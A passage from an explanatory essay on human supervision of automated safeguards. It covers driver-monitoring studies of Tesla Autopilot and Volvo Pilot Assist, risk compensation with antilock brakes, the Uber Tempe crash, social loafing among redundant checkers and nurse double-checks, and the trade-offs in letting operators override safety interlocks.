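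It is also unclear how much of this applies to real cockpits. The participants had ten minutes of practice, and the researchers had told them to focus on steering and fuel, although they also had to supervise the computer. Even the more reliable computer missed two malfunctions every ten minutes. If it had missed only one in 1,000, a participant would have waited about ten hours for a miss. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could be a problem even with automation more than 99% reliable, but they didn't test this.

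Handing the task back to operators now and then is a more acceptable way to vary their work than making a safeguard less reliable to keep them alert. In another experiment in the 1992 report, participants switched between manual and automatic control every ten minutes and had no lasting trouble returning to manual control. The experiment did not test whether switching made them better at catching failures.

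### Reminders to watch the road

Cars with partial automation can steer within a lane and keep their distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be able to take over at any time. These drivers are in much the same position as the people watching the gauges. Most of these cars therefore have a run-time monitor that checks the driver's attention and gives a reminder if it seems to lapse.

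Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how people adapt to such reminders. The researchers, from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lent a Tesla Model 3 for a month to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation. The drivers used Tesla's version, Autopilot, on 1,233 trips covering about 12,000 miles and received 3,858 reminders, roughly one every three miles.

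The car had a camera facing the driver, but at the time Autopilot relied on a sensor that detected whether somebody was turning the steering wheel slightly. If nobody was, the reminders could go through four stages:

1. The display showed a small grey icon of hands on a wheel, a written instruction to turn the wheel slightly, and a flashing blue light. There was no sound.
2. The icon turned red, the light flashed faster, and the car sounded one short tone.
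3. The car sounded two short tones.
4. A large red icon appeared, and the tone became continuous. The car slowed down, and the driver could not use Autopilot again on that trip.

Drivers ended 98% of the reminders at the first stage. Another 72 continued past it, and 16 of those reached the lockout. The table shows what changed over the month.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
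| Reminders that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Time until a driver with both hands off touched the wheel | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Drivers evidently learned how the reminders worked. They let far fewer escalate and ended the first stage a little sooner. But they also neglected the driving more in the seconds around each first-stage reminder. Compared with the first week, the share of that time they had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share they spent on phones, food and other activities rose by 9. They also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

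The change in where they looked is harder to interpret. They spent 9 percentage points more of their time looking down or over their shoulder, but 8 points less looking at the car's display, so their time looking at the road may have hardly changed.

The 26% rise in first-stage reminders probably understates how much drivers' behaviour changed. In the first week, most reminders came when the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor, whereas by the fourth week most came when both hands were off. Multiplying the rates in the table by the share of reminders that began with both hands off gives about 52 of these reminders per 1,000 miles in the first week and 189 in the fourth, more than three times as many. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers couldn't see the driver's hands in every video.

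Drivers could also end a reminder without paying any more attention to the road. They used a dial on the steering wheel for 14% of the reminders, and pushed the wheel with a knee or another part of the body for 3%. The first-stage reminder drew their eyes away from the road because it appeared only on the display. They looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 56% of the time during it.

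A driver who nudges the wheel with a knee and goes back to his phone knows he is passing the attention check without paying attention, so this resembles habitual approval more than complacency. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that if you train drivers to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that.

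Still, the study can't show that the reminders made drivers less attentive, because every driver had them. Drivers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car, and might have neglected the road even more without the reminders. The reminders had some immediate effect, as drivers had both hands off the wheel 48% of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 35% just after.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that slowing the car and locking the driver out deters serious misuse. This is plausible, since lockouts fell from nine to one, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Two drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on two seconds after a lockout, which suggests they had missed or misunderstood the message. The study also didn't measure crashes. Several short lapses may be safer than one long one, but at some point they become so frequent that the driver is barely supervising the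 car.

### The same drivers with and without automation

A companion study of Pilot Assist, a similar Volvo system, does have a comparison, because it recorded the same people driving with and without the system. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent Volvo S90s to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups. The table gives the percentage of highway driving time that each group spent on distractions needing both eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

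| Software | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Improved steering (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Improved steering and escalating reminders (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

At first, people using either of the earlier versions were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. After two weeks, they were more distracted with it. We would expect such a delay if people were becoming complacent, since they need time to learn that a system usually works. IIHS's summary that all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist fits the second half of the trial better than the first.

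The drivers with escalating reminders were the most distracted, but the reminders may not have been the cause. The researchers had recruited these drivers because they drove more on highways, and their training emphasised the benefits of the automation. They were also more distracted than the others during most of their manual driving.

The figures are uncertain, particularly for the earlier versions. The 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving by ten people, so one long distraction could have changed it noticeably. The drivers also chose when to use Pilot Assist. Some may have turned it on because the road was quiet and they wanted to eat, in which case the system was not the only cause of their distraction. A better test would randomly assign when drivers use it.

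If complacency comes from having nothing to do, it may help to let the driver do some of the steering. Some systems allow the driver to adjust the car's position in the lane, while others stop steering if the driver does. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 people who owned one kind or the other. Researchers showed them a video of a pickup towing a trailer along the edge of the next lane. Owners of systems that share the steering were 40% less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel while passing it, and 48% less likely when the trailer was weaving.

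These are answers to a video, not observations of driving, and the owners of different makes may differ in other ways. But a plausible explanation is that drivers have a reason not to intervene if touching the wheel switches the automation off, because they have to keep turning it back on.

### Whether risk compensation cancels the benefit

Antilock brakes are an unusually good test of risk compensation. They keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, which makes the car more stable, especially on wet roads. They performed very well on test tracks, and an analysis of German crashes predicted that fitting them to every car could reduce severe crashes by 10% to 15%.

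The theory of risk homeostasis holds that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk at a level they accept. If a device makes a car safer without changing that level, the theory predicts that drivers will become less cautious until the benefit is gone.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a study in Munich that tested this prediction by randomly assigning taxi drivers to taxis with and without antilock brakes. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and data on driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways drivers compensated for the brakes. For example, some were less attentive because they felt safer, and some overestimated how much the brakes would help in certain conditions.

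Evans reports in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the two groups of taxis had about the same crash rate but different types of crash. The crashes that antilock brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented, so the brakes probably reduced harm overall. In that case, compensation by drivers would have cancelled the reduction in crashes but not the whole benefit. Evans worked for General Motors, which sold cars with antilock brakes, though he also reports results unfavourable to the brakes.

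A finding of "no difference" also doesn't rule out a small benefit. A study would need roughly 800 crashes in each group to distinguish a 10% reduction from chance, and a smaller study could easily miss it.

The Munich result fits the break-even condition described earlier. If antilock brakes prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes, drivers cancel the benefit by increasing the remaining risk by only 11% to 18%.

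American crash data show a similar mix of gains and losses. Evans compared the 1991 versions of seven General Motors models, which had no antilock brakes, with the 1992 versions, which had them as standard. The newer cars had 10% fewer crashes on wet roads relative to dry ones. They also had 22% fewer crashes with pedestrians relative to other crashes, although this result fell just short of statistical significance. However, they had 39% more rollover crashes. On wet roads, they ran into the car ahead 32% less often, but other vehicles hit them from behind 30% more often.

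The increase in rear impacts could have happened without anyone becoming careless, because a car that stops in a shorter distance leaves less room for the driver behind, who may not have antilock brakes. So a safeguard can move some of the harm elsewhere even if its user behaves as before.

Evans's method can't easily detect risk compensation. In Texas, 15.7% of the antilock cars' crashes happened on wet roads, compared with 20.0% for the older cars. The lower share could mean that the brakes prevented crashes on wet roads, or that drivers who trusted them had more crashes on dry ones. Evans assumes for convenience that the brakes made no difference on dry roads.

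NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, summarises other studies in which extra single-vehicle crashes almost completely offset the benefit of antilock brakes. Some researchers blamed faster driving. To investigate, NHTSA lent people instrumented cars for two months, one month with antilock brakes and one without. Brake type had no significant effect on any driving measure. A month may be too short for habits to change, but the result is evidence against a large, immediate effect on how people drive.

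Antilock brakes seemed to increase deaths among people in the cars that had them, while reducing deaths among everyone else. *The antilock braking system anomaly* argues that the increase came from drivers using the brakes improperly, not from drivers taking more risks because they felt safer. It also cites data from 1996 to 1998, in which the increase was significantly smaller. This fits improper use, because drivers can learn to use new brakes, whereas risk-taking should if anything have grown as drivers came to trust them.

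Automatic emergency braking, which brakes by itself when a collision is imminent, seems to have kept more of its benefit. Reagan and colleagues write that cars with crash-avoidance features, including those that intervene, repeatedly show lower crash rates than cars without them. These comparisons count real crashes, so they already reflect any carelessness the features cause. People who buy such cars might already be more careful drivers, a problem that random assignment avoided in Munich. But a consistent reduction in crashes would be surprising if drivers usually cancelled the benefit by taking less care.

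Drivers may relax less with emergency braking than with Pilot Assist because emergency braking seldom comes on, so they get little practice at relying on it, whereas they feel Pilot Assist steering for the whole trip. Reagan and colleagues also class partial automation, such as Pilot Assist, as a convenience feature, not one designed to avoid crashes. If it prevents few crashes, any inattention it causes could easily make driving more dangerous overall.

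### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved both complacency and the removal of several other safeguards. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains why neither the car nor its operator braked in time.

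The Volvo came with its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had arranged for both to turn off whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered Uber's system incompatible with Volvo's because their radars used the same frequencies and the car had no way to prioritize one system's braking commands over the other's.

Uber's software could also brake in an emergency, but only after a one-second delay to verify the hazard and let the operator take over. Uber added the delay because a false alarm could cause extreme and unnecessary braking. This concern was reasonable, since Uber's test cars had already been in 37 crashes and incidents. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though NTSB does not say how many followed unnecessary braking.

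The car gave the operator no alert during the one-second delay. An alert at the start would have made the delay less dangerous. If the software calculated after the delay that the maximum braking it was allowed couldn't prevent the collision, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually instead of braking hard to lessen the impact.

Uber was therefore relying on the operator to deal with emergencies. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each test car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019).

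The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and changed the classification several times, but never identified her as a pedestrian. It wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path.

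The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph, and the one-second delay began. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and did not brake until after the impact.

The operator looked down at the centre console six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Fortune reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device. During the trip, she looked down there for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

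The NTSB calls this kind of distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's cars had completed it about 50,000 times, so she had good reason to think she would seldom have to intervene. But she was also breaking Uber's rule that operators must watch the road and keep their hands and feet close to the controls. A camera inside the car recorded where she looked, yet Uber had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her performance a few months earlier. The NTSB listed Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators as a contributing cause.

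Volvo later simulated how its own safety systems would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. The car was also travelling close to 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. Even so, Volvo's systems would have had a good chance of saving her. After the crash, Uber resolved the incompatibility and kept Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available while its own software was driving.

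Uber's software could hold back from braking because an operator was there to brake, and the operator looked away because the software was driving. Treating them as independent safeguards would have greatly overstated the protection they gave. An operator who looks down 34% of the time will miss the start of about a third of emergencies that arise at random moments. Two operators who each looked down that often, independently, would both miss the start of only about 12%. That share would be higher if each looked down more because the other was there.

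## Whether a second human checker catches more errors

A second checker usually catches some of the errors the first one misses, but often fewer than would be expected if the two checks were independent. People may check less carefully when they know someone else is also checking. In hospitals, the second checker often does little more than agree with the first.

If two checkers each find a share d of the errors, and they work independently, together they find

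1 − (1 − d)².

If two checkers each find 60% of errors independently, both miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so the pair finds 84%. If each finds 25% fewer because the other is there, each finds 45% and the pair finds about 70%. That is still better than one person working alone, but more than half of the gain from adding a second checker is lost.

People sometimes make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. In experiments, people have clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope in a group than alone. Loafing is worse when nobody can tell who contributed what. Sharing a task can also increase effort, for example if people compete or try to make up for a weak partner.

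### Two people watching the same machine

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested whether a second human checker catches more errors with 36 people at the Technical University of Berlin. Each ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes, ordering chemicals, changing coolant and checking a computer's diagnoses of problems in the reaction chambers. Checking a diagnosis fully meant clicking on two readings.

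Some participants worked alone. The researchers told the others that they shared the checking with the person at the next desk and that only the team's result counted. Participants working alone fully checked about 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while those with a partner fully checked about 85 each. The gap grew during the session because lone participants checked slightly more over time and paired participants checked slightly less.

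Together, the members of each pair checked an average of 125 different diagnoses, 11% more than a person working alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues suggest that loafing fully cancelled the benefit of a second person. That seems too strong, because an experiment with only about nine pairs could easily miss a real gain of this size. Two people working independently, each checking as often as the lone participants, would have covered about 137 diagnoses, so the pairs kept roughly half of the expected gain.

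Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, followed this with two experiments that also counted how many automation failures people found. Participants who shared the checking and expected no individual feedback cross-checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, a pair did no better than one person. Participants who shared the checking but expected individual feedback after the experiment checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

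The result without feedback is worse than in the calculation above, where a 25% drop still left the pair ahead by 70% to 60%. One possible reason is that the lone participants were already good at the task, so a second person had fewer missed failures to catch. If a lone checker finds more than about 89% of failures, a 25% drop cancels the whole gain from adding a partner. If a lone checker finds 95%, each partner would find 71% and the pair would find only 92%.

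Partners may also have missed the same failures, perhaps because the other tasks kept both busy at the same moments. If two people each find 45% of the failures, and both find the same 30% instead of the 20% expected by chance, they will find only 60% together. "No better" may again mean that any difference was too small for the experiment to detect.

### Checking after somebody else

Many second checks happen after the first one is finished. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes two experiments on such checks, which Cymek and Manzey published in 2022. Participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. When the second checker couldn't see the first checker's verdicts, neither reduced their effort.

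In the other experiment, the second checker saw the verdicts of a highly reliable first checker. Second checkers checked substantially less, found fewer defects, and didn't put the saved effort into their other work. First checkers, who knew that someone would see their verdicts, did not reduce their effort. Pairs still found more defects than lone checkers in both experiments.

Cymek's 2024 experiments both used a task that imitated reading mammograms. Participants searched 320 noisy images for 36 hidden copies of the letter E, using a small window that sharpened whatever was under it. In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks. In the other, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that they thought came from their partner but that the researchers had scripted. The marks were all correct for 240 images and then stopped, as if a reliable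 colleague had become tired.

| Share of targets found | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second inspector sees no marks | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Second inspector sees marks (last 80 images, when the marks had stopped) | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |

In both experiments, pairs found nearly twice as many targets as lone inspectors. In the first, they found more than the 64% of targets that two lone inspectors working independently would have found. People who thought they had a partner seemed to do slightly better than people working alone, though this difference could be due to chance.

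Seeing the marks did affect effort. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. But people working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from the second inspectors' time, so it isn't clear that the second inspectors were loafing.

Second checkers probably helped more here than in the 2018 experiments because the task was so hard. A lone inspector missed about 60% of the targets, which left plenty for a partner to find. The partners also never met or worked together. The researchers combined their results afterwards, so neither could persuade the other to ignore something suspicious.

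The extra detections came with more false alarms. In the first experiment, pairs raised 3.0 false alarms per 320 images, compared with 1.6 for lone inspectors. According to Cymek, studies of real mammograms have had mixed results. Some found that adding a second reader slightly increased the number of cancers detected, others found no difference, and one reported that a high rate of false alarms outweighed the benefit of detecting more cancers.

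The first checker's reliability also matters. In a document-checking study that Cymek cites, second checkers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first checker, but not after a less reliable one. People seem to relax most when there are few errors left to find. This limits the damage, but leaves them least prepared when a usually reliable first checker misses more errors than normal.

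### Checking after a robot

The first checker can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others believed a robot arm called Panda had already inspected the boards and marked the defects. They had seen it at work and could hear it behind a partition, but it did not actually inspect the boards.

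The robot's marks were correct on the first 240 boards. On the last 80, it missed 5 of the 24 defects. People working with the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while people working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups spent about the same time searching, uncovered about the same area of each board, and said they had tried hard and felt responsible. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with the robot kept looking at the boards but paid less attention to what they saw.

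Besides social loafing, the rarity of unmarked defects could explain the difference. People working alone found defects throughout the session, while those with the robot had gone through 240 boards without seeing a defect it hadn't marked. People are known to miss rare targets more often, even when they work alone. The difference was also only just statistically significant, and probably would not have been under a stricter, two-sided test.

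Even an inattentive person helped the robot catch more defects. Over the whole experiment, the robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the average student raised the total to about 94.3. An attentive second checker would have raised it to about 95.2, so inattention more than doubled the number of missed defects, from about 0.8 to 1.7. The combination still found far more defects than people working alone, who found about 80%, or roughly 77.

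The effect could be larger in a factory. Linda Onnasch, one of the researchers, says in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* (Brewer Gillham, 2023) that motivation tends to fall much further in long, routine shifts with little feedback. Students in a laboratory know that somebody is watching them, but they have no reason to fear letting a faulty product through, so a skilled inspector might take more care. Cymek says the researchers need to test this in real workplaces.

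### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The nurses nearly always did the required double-checks, but rarely did them independently. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, reports rates of more than 90% for compliance and about 1% for fully independent checks.

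Most of the double-checks were "primed", meaning that the second nurse already knew what she was supposed to find. If a colleague tells her the dose and asks her to confirm it, she may never calculate it herself. Primed double-checks led to no fewer errors than single checks, and the errors were no less serious. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

When nurses double-checked a drug though no rule required it, errors were less likely and less serious, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), a summary of the same study. A nurse who asks for a second opinion because something looks wrong probably wants a real answer, whereas a nurse following a rule may only want a signature. But nobody assigned these checks at random, so more careful nurses may both ask for more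 checks and make fewer mistakes.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The error rate was 29% lower with double-checking, as if the second nurse caught 29% of the errors the first one missed. The researchers questioned whether such a small difference mattered clinically. If each check took 6.4 minutes, as it did for the nurses Westbrook and colleagues observed, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. That might be worthwhile for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose, but not for a mild painkiller.

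Other field evidence is weaker still:

- *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that switched to single-checking for drugs that had required two nurses. Staff reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. These numbers are far too small to show whether the change was safe.
- *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units for newborn babies. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double-check were not significantly worse than those that checked everything, so differences in how units record errors may explain the result.

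A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies it compared had not established whether the checks were independent, so they don't show whether an independent second check fails to help or whether nurses seldom do one.

Nurses have practical reasons for cutting checks short. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and the belief that a check is unnecessary. *Opioid Room of Horrors* reports that even in a simulation of giving opioids, where other work didn't compete with patient safety, staff completed a median of only one of the seven steps in the double-check. A hospital that wants independent checks may have to require fewer, so that nurses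 have time to do them properly.

### Sagan's extra guards

Scott Sagan's argument about nuclear security goes further than the evidence from pairs of checkers. He claims that adding people can eventually make protection worse, through shared failures, shirking and overconfidence. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, he adds that officials still have an incentive to hire guards after a disaster, because they need to show that they are doing something.

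Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model in which a single guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. In his reply, Bunn found it more plausible that each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a fixed percentage of its current level. The table applies the formula for independent checkers to both versions.

| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points (Sagan) | Each extra guard cuts effectiveness by 15% (Bunn) | Each extra guard cuts effectiveness by 5% (Bunn) |
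| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, a sixth guard makes the site defenceless, which is hard to believe. Bunn notes that many facilities worldwide employ large numbers of guards, so the people who run them evidently don't expect this. In his versions, extra guards soon add little protection but do little harm.

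Bunn also gives reasons why guards might become more effective as their numbers grow. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay and fight if there were more of them. One traitor also matters less among 20 guards than among five, and a larger force can assign two people to every critical task, which makes it harder for a traitor acting alone to cause a disaster.

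*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Shared failures could make extra guards counterproductive, while shirking made extra guards less efficient and worsened the effect of shared failures. But a simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, and Bunn wrote in 2004 that no public data showed how strong these effects were in real guard forces.

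The Berlin experiments provide some data on shirking, though not from guards. In 2016, having a partner lowered the share of diagnoses that each person checked from 78% to 59%, a larger drop than Sagan assumed. But the experiments involved at most two people, and even Sagan's model shows a benefit from the second person. They support his claim that people shirk, but not his claim that a fourth or fifth guard makes a site less safe. They also didn't test whether organisations take bigger risks when they feel better protected.

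Bunn proposed collecting better data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a nuclear site, using equipment similar to laser tag. Sites could vary the number of guards and compare the results. Bunn acknowledges that guards know when an exercise is taking place, so they are unlikely to shirk during it. Airport X-ray machines offer a way around this problem because they insert fake images of weapons among the real bags, mainly to keep screeners used to finding rare threats. Since the fake images are already identified, the machines could also record how many each screener misses during ordinary work, with and without a second screener.

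## When operators should be able to overrule a safeguard

Operators should be able to overrule a safeguard if they can usually tell when it is wrong, and if overriding it by mistake wouldn't do too much harm. Mistakes by operators and by automatic systems have both contributed to accidents. At Three Mile Island, operators cut back emergency cooling that the reactor needed. In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots fought an automatic system that was responding to a false reading.

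Designers can make a safeguard a hard limit, which nobody can override in normal use, like the door switch on a microwave oven. They can let operators override it with some effort or a stated reason, as when a supervisor has to authorise a restart. Or they can make it advisory, like a warning light, which leaves the operator free to carry on. Someone with a screwdriver may still bypass a hard limit, as machinists do with door interlocks.

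### Comparing the two mistakes

Suppose a safeguard stops a production line 1,000 times a year, 900 times for a real hazard and 100 times because a sensor is wrong. Overriding a correct stop does $50,000 of harm on average, and obeying a false one does $20,000, mostly in spoiled material.

With a hard limit, operators can't override any of the 100 false stops, which cost $2 million a year. If the safeguard is only advisory, operators might override 80% of the false stops but also 10% of the correct ones. The 90 wrong overrides cost $4.5 million and the 20 remaining false stops cost $0.4 million, for a total of $4.9 million. If operators have to phone a supervisor and give a reason, they might override only 60% of the false stops but just 1% of the correct ones. The total then falls to $1.25 million.

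The best choice depends on the costs and on how often the safeguard is right. In the table, operators override the same percentages of stops as before, and the figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| Situation | Hard limit | Override with a reason | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As described above | 2.0 | 1.25 | 4.9 |
| A wrong override does $1 million of harm | 2.0 | 9.8 | 90.4 |
| A false stop does $500,000 of harm | 50.0 | 20.45 | 14.5 |
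| 900 of the 1,000 stops are false | 18.0 | 7.25 | 4.1 |

More generally, let v be the share of interventions that are correct. Operators override a share a of the correct interventions and a share b of the wrong ones. If overriding a correct intervention does harm H, and letting a wrong one stand does harm W, then allowing overrides is better than a hard limit when

b/a > (v/(1 − v)) × (H/W).

In the first row of the table, the right-hand side is 9 × 2.5, or 22.5, so operators must be more than 22.5 times as likely to override a false stop as a correct one. They are only 8 times as likely with advice (80% compared with 10%), but 60 times as likely when they must give a reason.

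Overrides can hardly do more good than harm when a safeguard is very reliable. If only one intervention in 1,000 is wrong, and overriding a correct intervention does as much harm as accepting a wrong one, operators have to be more than 999 times as likely to override a wrong intervention as a correct one. They also get little practice at recognizing wrong interventions, because they rarely see one.

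Requiring operators to give a reason, as in the example, may not make them think. Physicians told researchers in Alabama that they picked meaningless reasons to get past drug alerts. It is probably more useful to make operators check something before an override, such as a second gauge, than to make them type something.

### Whether rules limit people or guide them

Researchers disagree about how far workers should follow safety rules, and the same disagreement applies to overriding safeguards. Hale and Borys reviewed research since 1986 in *Working to rule, or working safely?* and found two views. Some see rules as fixed limits that an organisation imposes on workers, and violations as bad behaviour that managers should suppress. Others see rules as guides that workers develop and adapt, because no rulebook can cover the variety of real work. *Rationalizing violation* likewise describes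 the literature as sharply divided over whether breaking rules is dangerous or a reasonable way to cope.

In the book chapter *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, James Reason, who developed the Swiss cheese model, gives examples that support each view. In one, two people are inspecting an oil pipeline when one jumps into a pit and is overcome by hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas. His colleague has been trained to stay out and radio for help, but he jumps in too. Reason writes that this has happened several times, with fatal results. A barrier that nobody could cross might have saved the second man.

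The emergency procedure on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, required staff to gather in the galley area, near the top. After an explosion on 6 July 1988, those who followed the procedure were in the path of a later fireball, and most of them died. Some divers disobeyed, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and reached a rescue boat.

Reason concludes that whether it is good to obey or break a rule depends on whether the rule suits the situation. This is true, but a worker has to judge that before anybody knows the outcome. Reason's impression is that even the best trouble-shooters get it right only about half the time, and everyone else does much worse. If so, the freedom to improvise is valuable mainly where a wrong guess is survivable, or where following the rule would clearly lead to disaster.

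How specific a rule is also matters. In *Safety regulation*, Hale, Borys and Adams distinguish three kinds of rule: goals ("drive safely"), process rules (assess the risks before a new task) and action rules (wear a hard hat on a building site). Action rules are easy to check and leave little to interpret. However, more specific rules have more exceptions, and following a rule where it doesn't fit may occasionally be dangerous. People still tend to want specific rules for emergencies because there is so little time to decide.

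An interlock is effectively an action rule that a machine enforces, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses. A hard limit works best when exceptions are rare or the hazard develops too quickly for anyone to think. Where exceptions are common, designers should either build them into the safeguard or let somebody override it.

### What predicts rule-breaking

Managers who see violations as bad behaviour tend to rely on supervision and punishment. Reason describes a study that tested this approach on 182 operators on a North Sea platform. Detection and punishment explained only 20% of the variation in how much people broke rules. A model with four other factors explained 64%: how likely people thought they were to break a rule, whether they saw a better way of working, how skilled they felt, and how well the job was planned. Adding detection and punishment to that model raised the figure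 only to 67%.

The study doesn't fully support Reason's inference that stricter enforcement would bring only marginal improvements. One of the four factors is the worker's own forecast of whether he will break the rule, which predicts whether he does but doesn't explain why. Supervision may also have varied little among people on the same platform. If so, it couldn't explain much of the difference between them, even if removing it would make everyone break the rules more often.

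His evidence on bad procedures is more persuasive. In the nuclear industry, he reports, nearly 70% of human performance problems could be traced to procedures that were wrong, out of date, unworkable or missing. In a survey of 4,000 people at a petrochemical plant in England, 56% of operators and 51% of managers used unofficial notes on doing the job. Workers who didn't follow the official procedures gave reasons such as not knowing that a procedure existed, or that the job wouldn't get done if they followed it to the letter, and punishing them would leave the procedures unchanged.

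### How rules come to require violations

Some rules become unworkable because organisations keep adding to them. *Organizational controls and safety* (Reason, Parker and Lawton, 1998) critically reviews how companies use rules to restrict workers to actions the company considers safe and productive. Reason's later chapter explains that after an accident, the company usually bans the action that contributed to it. Each ban reduces the range of permitted actions, though the job may require as wide a range as before. Eventually, workers can't do some jobs without breaking a rule.

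Reason gives the example of railway shunters, who join wagons together. British Rail's rule book prohibited them from standing between wagons while an engine pushed one set towards another. They were supposed to wait until the wagons stopped. But sometimes the coupling was too short to connect except in the moment when the wagons met and compressed the buffers, so the only immediate way to join them was to stand in between. Shunters died between the buffers every year, in numbers Reason calls unacceptable.

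He adds that people often keep breaking a rule after the original need has passed because they find it easier to work that way. The violation itself may do no harm, but it can put someone where an ordinary mistake, such as misjudging a wagon's speed, could be fatal.

A hard limit would have made the railway, rather than the shunters, deal with the short couplings. If a device had physically kept shunters out from between moving wagons, the railway couldn't have joined those wagons and would have had to fit longer couplings. A written rule let the railway ban the practice while still getting the wagons joined. But the shunters might have bypassed the device, particularly if the railway had taken years to replace the couplings.

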